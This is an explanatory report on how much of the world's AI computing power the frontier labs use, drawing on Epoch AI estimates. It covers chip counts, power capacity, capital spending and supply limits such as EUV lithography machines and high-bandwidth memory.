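# Compute headroom at frontier AI labs and the economics of scaling beyond it

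## What compute headroom means and how it is measured

Compute headroom is the part of the world's AI computing power that the best-resourced AI developers, usually called frontier labs, do not yet use. The five frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. At least two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have recently increased their computing power at a faster rate than the world as a whole. A company can do this for some years by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but as that share approaches 100%, the company's growth has to slow to the rate at which world supply grows, unless that rate rises.

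In May 2026, Josh You worked through the consequences in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. The ownership estimates draw on chip sales, and the use estimates draw on ownership, so an error in the sales figures would affect both.

### Chips, data centres and rental contracts

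An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous number of simultaneous multiplications and additions that AI models require. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a launch price of $34,000 for the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

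A data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and stands a little over two metres tall. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant flows through metal plates on the equipment. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion in construction and equipment and take around two years to build.

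Few young companies can pay for such sites themselves, so most rent. Under a cloud rental contract, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle or CoreWeave owns the chips, and a lab pays to use a certain number of them for a certain time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an industry analyst who describes five-year contracts as typical. Providers usually charge per chip per hour. At $2 an hour, 20,000 H100s cost about $350 million a year. Because contracts last so long, most headroom consists of chips that other companies already hold, often under commitments with years left to run.

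### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their compute. The owners are mostly hyperscalers, the companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A ranking by ownership would leave out two of the most important labs almost entirely, and it would overstate how much compute other labs have for their frontier models. Google rents a large part of its chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and Meta needs many of its own to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic.

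Headroom concerns what a lab can use, so the relevant count is of working chips available to it, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's count includes chips that are idle part of the time because it has no figures for how much each lab uses its chips.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and it is debatable whose compute that is. Epoch AI follows each lab's bookkeeping. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve its models this way and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI does not count them as OpenAI's. This choice can change the estimate of a lab's compute by around 10% to 25%. Compute at Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is hard to count for a different reason, which is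 that frontier AI is not clearly separate from the parent company's other uses of the same technology.

### Three units and their growth rates

The main unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. To convert a fleet of chips into H100e, Epoch AI compares each chip's rated speed with that of an H100:

H100e = number of chips × (operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format widely used for AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

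These are theoretical speeds. A chip's actual speed also depends on its memory, its links to other chips and the software, and can differ greatly from the theoretical one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for "agentic inference", which means running models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A fleet's H100e can therefore be a poor measure of how much work the fleet can do for customers.

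Compute can also be measured in gigawatts of IT power, the peak electricity draw of the computing equipment. Companies disclose power more readily than chip counts, and OpenAI's yearly power figures are the firmest evidence of any lab's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other building loads add 20% to 50%, and a company that announces "one gigawatt" often does not specify whether that includes them. In its model, Epoch AI assigns a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures refer to IT power.

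A dollar figure for compute can refer to either the cost of building a data centre or a lab's yearly rental bill. Epoch AI uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works.

A fleet grows faster in H100e than in gigawatts because newer chips do more work per watt. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws 1,453 watts. Nvidia's later GB200 draws 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times the work, so a gigawatt of H100s comes to about 690,000 H100e and a gigawatt of GB200s to about 1.2 million. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while its computing power quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The fourfold rate is converted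 from the power figures using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, so it is not independent evidence for them.

Newer chips also do more per dollar. Epoch AI found that the computing power bought by an average dollar of chip spending rose by about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If spending grows by 70% in a year and price-performance by 49%, the compute purchased grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.5. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then close to doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Josh You's essay uses the longer-run historical rate of about 30% a year. The cost of further growth depends considerably on which of these rates continues.

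Chips' computing power per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so a dollar of chips uses roughly as much electricity as before. Gigawatts and chip spending have therefore grown at similar rates, and both understate growth in computing power.

### Stock and new supply

The stock is all the AI compute in operation at a given date, and a lab's share is its fraction of that stock. New supply is the compute the world adds in a year. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were running at that date if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. A lab with 2 million H100e would have 12.5% of the stock under the first estimate and 17% under the second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, but this matters less than the delay, because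 sales have grown so fast that most of the stock shipped in the last two years.

Stock and new supply can grow at different rates for a time, but the stock's growth rate moves towards that of new supply. Suppose the stock triples in a year, from 100 units to 300, so new supply is 200. If new supply then grows 2.5-fold a year, the next additions are 500 and 1,250, and the stock reaches 800 and then 2,050. The stock's annual growth falls from 3-fold to about 2.7-fold and then to about 2.6-fold. A comparison of a lab's growth with the world's should therefore specify whether the world figure is for stock or new supply.

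### What the labs do with compute

Labs divide their compute among training, experiments and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model for release. Experiments are runs that test research ideas, many of which never reach a product. Inference is running finished models to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and R&D, and that in 2024 experiments used more of its R&D compute than final training runs did.

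Compute growth matters because AI progress has so far come with it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. An earlier Epoch AI report recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year for a wider set of models. Evidence on the newest models is thin because several labs stopped giving details. Epoch AI describes progress over this period as "dominated by scale", but that is a judgement, since software and data improved too and their effects are hard to separate. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a breakdown in which about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from faster chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew only about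 2.3-fold a year from 2019, by Epoch AI's count. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and the rest suggests that single training runs were using a growing share of the world's chips.

### The argument in outline

Josh You's argument in Epoch AI's essay runs in five steps, which differ in how much evidence stands behind them.

1. The frontier labs use a minority of the world's AI compute. This is a measurement, though an indirect one. The essay puts the five together at probably less than half of the working total at the end of 2025, and warns that its estimates are more tentative than the institute's standard data.
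2. The leading labs' compute grows faster than the total. For the past this is again measurement: OpenAI grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock about threefold in 2025. For the coming years it is a forecast from spending plans and signed contracts, and Josh You cautions that so short a record does not establish a stable trend.
3. If the difference lasts, the labs use up the headroom within years. This is arithmetic. Fourfold growth against threefold multiplies a share by 4/3 each year, which takes a share of 20% to about 80% in five years.
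4. After that, the labs can grow only as fast as the world's compute does. This too is arithmetic, and it holds for a share of anything. How near to 100% the labs could get in practice is a separate question, since other users will want chips as well.
5. At present spending levels, continued fourfold growth would then require large economic change. This is a forecast with a calculation inside it. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and would have to more than double annually, which Josh You considers feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

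The argument depends most on the assumption that the labs' compute will keep growing faster than the world's. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed to the world's growth rate, their share would stay constant and the headroom would last indefinitely, but their fourfold growth would still have ended. Josh You expects that within the next few years the labs' compute growth will slow, the labs will dominate the industry, or both. He does not expect progress to stop then, because even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years and chips would keep improving.

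## How much of the world's AI compute the leading labs use

At the end of 2025, the five frontier labs together used about 6 million H100e, probably a third to a half of all AI compute in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for almost half of the five labs' total. Epoch AI published estimates for each lab in September 2026, and its *Leading AI companies* listed no newer edition in late November.

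| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
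| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements about two data centres |

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the intervals come from drawing many random values for each uncertain input and keeping the middle 90% of the results. Some of the input ranges are based on data and others on guesswork. OpenAI's and DeepMind's intervals overlap so much that either lab could have had more compute. The estimates do not yet cover Chinese labs.

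### From OpenAI's power figures to chips

OpenAI's power figure for the end of 2025 was an estimate it gave during that year. Epoch AI converts it into H100e in four steps.

1. **Power.** The starting point is 1,900 megawatts. Epoch AI allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, for some error in OpenAI's own count, and for a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other building loads. The result is a median of 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.
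2. **Chip types.** OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that what it added each year resembled what Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier. The split follows power draw. If Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60 of every 100 megawatts that OpenAI added.
3. **Watts per chip.** A server uses 1,275 watts for each H100 in it and 1,833 for each GB200. Epoch AI multiplies these by about 1.14 to cover networking and other IT equipment, which gives 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
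4. **H100e.** By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. That combination draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts and does the work of 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100s, so a megawatt supplies about 945 H100e.

Multiplying 945 H100e per megawatt by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it also includes A100s, which do less work per watt. The estimate also depends on the installation delay, since OpenAI would have had fewer Blackwells running by December if chips took longer to install. Uncertainty about the delay alone can lower the estimate by 17% or raise it by 16%.

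Rounding makes the disclosed figures less precise for the early years. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, which could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so its power could have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024. For 2025, the range is only 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, without using the power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the hourly price of a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The result is close to the power-based estimate, which makes a large error in that estimate less likely.

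The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. The power figures therefore put the growth of OpenAI's compute in 2025 at 4.5-fold, while the spending figures put it at only 3.2-fold, barely faster than the world's threefold growth. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, whereas the spending method requires assumptions about prices and about when in the year OpenAI spent the money. That choice seems reasonable, and the intervals overlap, but OpenAI's lead over world growth in 2025 is less certain than its total compute at the end of that year.

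### Why Anthropic's figure rests on a rival's memo

Anthropic did not give its power capacity or mix of chips in the filing for its planned stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The best available figure is OpenAI's estimate, in a memo to investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI was estimating another company's capacity and had an interest in appearing well ahead, so Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

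Anthropic's chips come from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of Anthropic's 1,377 megawatts and supplied 754 H100e per megawatt, while the rest of the fleet supplied 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Evidence from data centres supports a total of this size. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site in Mississippi held about 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its main user. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Google and Nvidia chips.

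Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo implies that it had almost three-quarters of OpenAI's power. At OpenAI's average cost, $6.8 billion would pay for about 0.7 million H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Trainium and Google chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, which could explain part of the difference.

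Timing could explain more of the gap. Tom's Hardware, citing the filing, reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the full-year figure of $6.8 billion covers the same costs, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, and its fleet in December was much larger than its average for the year. OpenAI's spending also rose during 2025, so timing is unlikely to explain all of it.

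### Why the Google and Meta intervals are wide

Google and Meta own many more chips than their frontier labs use, and neither company publishes the split. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine learning compute served Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

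0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of 3.42 million, or about 1.58 million H100e

Both percentages are largely guesses. The interval for the second runs from 40% to 81%. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that training for DeepMind took about 40% of Google's total capacity. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because DeepMind's training and its consumer products would fill nearly all of the half that does not serve Google Cloud.

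Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reports a cost category that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development spending. Google pays less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's, so DeepMind could have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI. However, the category includes salaries and other expenses, and Alphabet does not report how much of it goes to compute.

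For Meta, Epoch AI starts from 1.72 million H100e in operation, assigns 52% to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 90,000 that the company may have rented. Its range for the lab's share is 33% to 81%, which it describes as "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this included spending unrelated to AI. Analysts said on a podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's AI chips went to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

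SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centres. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running in December. Epoch AI gives 635,000 H100e in its documentation and 615,000 in its announcement, a difference too small to affect the shares below.

### The labs' share of working compute

About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

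| Working stock | OpenAI and Anthropic (2.93 million) | All five labs (6.13 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million H100e | 18% | 38% |
| 12 million H100e | 24% | 51% |

The 51% figure is too high because a longer delay would also leave the labs with fewer working chips. The medians for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs assume a delay of about three months. With a six-month delay, their combined total would fall from about 2.6 million to 2.1 million H100e, and the five labs' combined share would be about 47%. OpenAI's estimate would also fall somewhat.

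Some evidence supports the shorter delay. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had reduced this to "within weeks". But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company receives them. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 also waited months in early 2025 because racks overheated.

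Assuming the same delay for all chips also tends to understate how many are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work at once. The world's stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e sold to 20 million. A uniform one-year delay would put the working stock at 6.7 million, but the true figure would be one-third of 20 million plus two-thirds of 6.7 million, or about 11 million. Overall, 16 million seems the better estimate, though nobody has measured the delay across the industry.

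The five labs' medians add up to 6.13 million H100e, but the median for their combined compute is probably a little higher, because DeepMind's and Meta's intervals extend further above their medians than below. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the total would be roughly 5 to 7.5 million H100e, or 31% to 47% of 16 million. But some of the errors are linked. A wrong assumption about installation delay would move several estimates in the same direction, while a mistake about who uses Google's chips could raise DeepMind's figure and lower Anthropic's.

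Epoch AI's world total includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI is least confident about its figure for Amazon. The total leaves out smaller makers and Meta's own chips. Including them would lower the labs' share slightly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a lower world total, Epoch AI's January figure, which the later estimate of 20 million has replaced.

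### What uses the rest

Of the 16 million H100e in operation, almost 10 million were outside the five labs. On Epoch AI's median assumptions, Google used about 0.7 million of these for internal purposes other than DeepMind's, such as search, advertising and maps. Meta used about 0.8 million, mainly for recommendations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute sold, which would be another 0.8 million H100e in operation.

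This leaves about 7.5 million H100e. Epoch AI suggests likely uses for this compute but doesn't estimate how much goes to each. Some probably goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and to developers of models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models of their own, but Epoch AI has not been able to estimate the scale.

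### Models that cloud companies serve

Some of the remaining chips run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's.

Microsoft's chips could reasonably be counted as OpenAI's, because they served OpenAI's models to customers and earned it revenue, as much of its own compute does. But OpenAI could not move them to research, and its 20% share of the revenue was probably well below what it earned from serving customers itself. The case for counting them is weaker from April 2026, when a renegotiation ended OpenAI's share of this revenue.

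By a high estimate, the chips Microsoft used for OpenAI's models equalled 25% of OpenAI's fleet, or about 0.44 million H100e. The amount for Anthropic was smaller. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of 2025 revenue, from which Epoch AI infers that customers spent roughly $1 billion on Claude models through those partners. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so serving these customers took only about 10% of its fleet, or 0.12 million H100e.

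OpenAI and Anthropic would have had just under 18% of the 16 million H100e in operation if neither lab's hosted models counted, and about 21% if both labs' did. For all five labs, the shares would be 38% and 41%. In its May essay, Epoch AI allowed for Microsoft's chips to equal as much as 50% of OpenAI's fleet, which would raise the two labs' share to 24%. Whether hosted models are counted therefore probably matters less than the installation delay.

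It may matter more in later estimates. In early 2026, OpenAI claimed that Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $30 billion would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI believed more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The labs' share rose during 2025. Epoch AI has estimated each lab's compute at the end of 2024, though with less evidence than for 2025.

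| Lab | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold |
| All five | 1,464,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2-fold |

If the working stock tripled in 2025, as the number of chips sold did, the five labs' share rose from about 27% to 38%, and OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from about 11% to 18%. The growth rates are weaker evidence than the 2025 totals. Epoch AI calls its 2024 figure for DeepMind's share of Google's compute "a fairly unprincipled guess". Anthropic's 5.7-fold increase compares a 2024 figure derived from spending with a 2025 figure derived from power. Estimating the 2025 figure from spending gives a much lower result,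 so the change of method could account for a large part of the increase.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, about $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that it spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that Epoch AI cites.

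In most years a lab's compute would grow faster than its spending because newer chips do more per dollar, but this may not hold for 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), it ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than those in its long-term contracts. Part of the rise in its spending therefore reflects higher prices.

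Physical evidence also shows that Anthropic's compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company gained about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, which it rents from SpaceX, and about 200,000 at Project Rainier. If the estimate for December 2025 is right, these additions alone brought its total to almost 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, close to OpenAI's total six months earlier.

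SpaceX has disclosed more recent capacity figures than any of the others. The company reported 1.4 gigawatts on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier (Heffernan, 2026, *SpaceX*). On 25 September, Elon Musk gave chip counts for both Colossus sites, equivalent to about 1.67 million H100e. SpaceXAI cannot use all of this compute, because Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from October. Subtracting both leaves around 1.1 million H100e of the chips then running, before subtracting the parts of Colossus 2 that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and to Reflection AI, a smaller developer. SpaceX's fleet had roughly tripled since December, but the compute left for its own lab had not quite doubled.

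## How fast the world's supply of AI compute can grow

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100.

Annual growth in new compute supply is the growth factor of chip spending multiplied by that of price-performance. Hyperscalers have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. That implies new supply grows 2.2-fold a year if price-performance improves by 30% a year, the figure Epoch AI used in its May essay, and 2.5-fold at its later estimate of 49%. The later estimate adjusts for inflation, while companies report capital spending in current dollars, but the unadjusted gain of 45% also gives about 2.5-fold growth.

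The higher rate has somewhat better support. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance as it did nine years earlier, which is also a gain of close to 49% a year. This compares only two chips, but it suggests that the recent rate isn't due only to the move to Blackwell.

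Both rates can be far off in any single year. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the gain in 2025 was 91%. With spending up 70%, new supply would grow 2.1-fold in a year like 2024 and 3.2-fold in a year like 2025. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

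The formula can be checked against 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of chip spending in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. This 63% rise is close to the growth in hyperscaler capital spending. Combined with the 91% gain in price-performance, it implies that new supply grew 3.1-fold, compared with 2.7-fold in the essay. A difference of this size is not surprising, because the two calculations measure performance differently and the essay's figure is for installed chips, while the spending figures are for chips sold.

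### From new supply to the stock

The stock of chips sold tripled to about 20 million H100e in 2025, so about 13.3 million H100e were added that year. The table shows the projected total at both growth rates, in millions of H100e.

| Year | Added, at 2.2-fold growth | Stock | Growth of stock | Added, at 2.5-fold growth | Stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
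| 2026 | 29 | 49 | 2.5-fold | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 65 | 114 | 2.3-fold | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 142 | 256 | 2.2-fold | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

The growth rate of the compute stock moves towards that of new supply because each year's additions become a smaller share of the stock. Additions during 2025 made up two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year. If additions grew 2.2-fold in 2026, their share would fall to 59%. This projection doesn't account for retired chips or installation delays.

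Measured growth has slowed in a similar way. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth was threefold in 2025, and in November Epoch AI reported 2.6-fold growth over a year, which falls between the table's two figures for 2026.

Sales of Google's chips grew faster. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, which was twice the second quarter's H100e total. In 2025, all chip companies together sold an average of 3.3 million H100e a quarter.

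### Capital spending from 2025 to 2028

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers spent $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter. It expects spending of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 projection is what spending would total if it kept growing 70% a year from its first-quarter level. At that rate, annual spending would have been about $450 billion in 2025 and would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027.

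It is uncertain whether the companies can keep this up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five largest were on track, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more than their operations brought in.

Totals for all AI capital spending are larger and less certain than hyperscaler totals. They include spending by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and suppliers, while hyperscaler totals include some spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's essay projected that AI spending would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, and used $1 trillion as a possible figure for 2027.

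Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects more. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), he put the total at a little over $1 trillion in 2026. He gave about $2 trillion for 2027 at one point in the interview and "more than $2 trillion" for 2028 at another, so his 2027 forecast is rough. His total includes both chips and the machines for chip factories. Chip prices already have to cover the cost of those machines, so he may be counting some money twice.

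Capital spending can also take years to become compute. In an earlier interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dylan Patel said that a big part of Google's planned $180 billion for 2026 would go to deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029 and to data centres due in 2027. Part of this year's rapid growth in spending therefore supports growth in compute two or three years later, provided that chips are available for those sites.

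### Lithography machines and their mirrors

Chip factories (fabs) make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, for $300 million to $400 million each. Dylan Patel expects these machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He estimates how many are needed to supply one gigawatt of Rubin chips a year as follows.

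1. A gigawatt requires about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic chips (3 nanometre), 6,000 of an older type (5 nanometre) and 170,000 of memory.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes roughly 590,000 passes a year.
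4. Two million passes therefore take about three and a half machines.

Fabs had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML can make about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if fabs made nothing else.

This limit is well above current production. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts of chips in 2026 would use about 105 machines, or roughly a third of those installed by the end of the year. Seventy gigawatts in 2028 would use 245, or about half. Lithography would start to limit AI only as AI chips took capacity that makers of phone, computer and other chips also want. The calculation assumes that every machine performs like today's, though ASML keeps making them faster.

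ASML cannot quickly increase its output because its suppliers work at small scale. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of tin three times to make them emit EUV light, and about 18 mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss direct this light onto the wafer. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the layers or the curve can ruin it. Sixty machines a year require only about a thousand such mirrors, and Dylan Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand highly specialised people doing this work. After assembling and testing a machine, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

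Older fabs could be a way around the shortage, because they can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted both interviews and is not related to Dylan Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 is about a third as fast on paper as a recent chip in the same number format. Dylan Patel replied that the real difference is larger, because large models run on many chips at once and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He estimates that Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as Hopper at running some open models, although on paper it is only two or three times as fast. Companies might still reopen old production lines if compute became valuable enough, but each wafer would supply much less useful work.

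### Factory space and memory

In 2026 and 2027 the tighter limit is cleanroom space for the machines. TSMC's existing fabs are full, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Dylan Patel says that when Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026.

The shortage of memory is worse. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A stack of the type used with Rubin transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge transfers at most about 0.13. With ordinary memory, much of an AI chip's computing power would sit idle waiting for data. HBM holds only a third to a quarter as much data per unit of wafer area as ordinary memory, so every gigabyte for an AI chip displaces three or four gigabytes for phones and computers.

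Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for three or four years. Models that reason at length need a lot of memory, but this demand took about a year to raise prices, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. Dylan Patel does not expect the new fabs to add much output before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, more memory for AI has to come mostly from supply that would have gone into other products. He projects that smartphone sales could fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mainly through cuts to cheaper phones.

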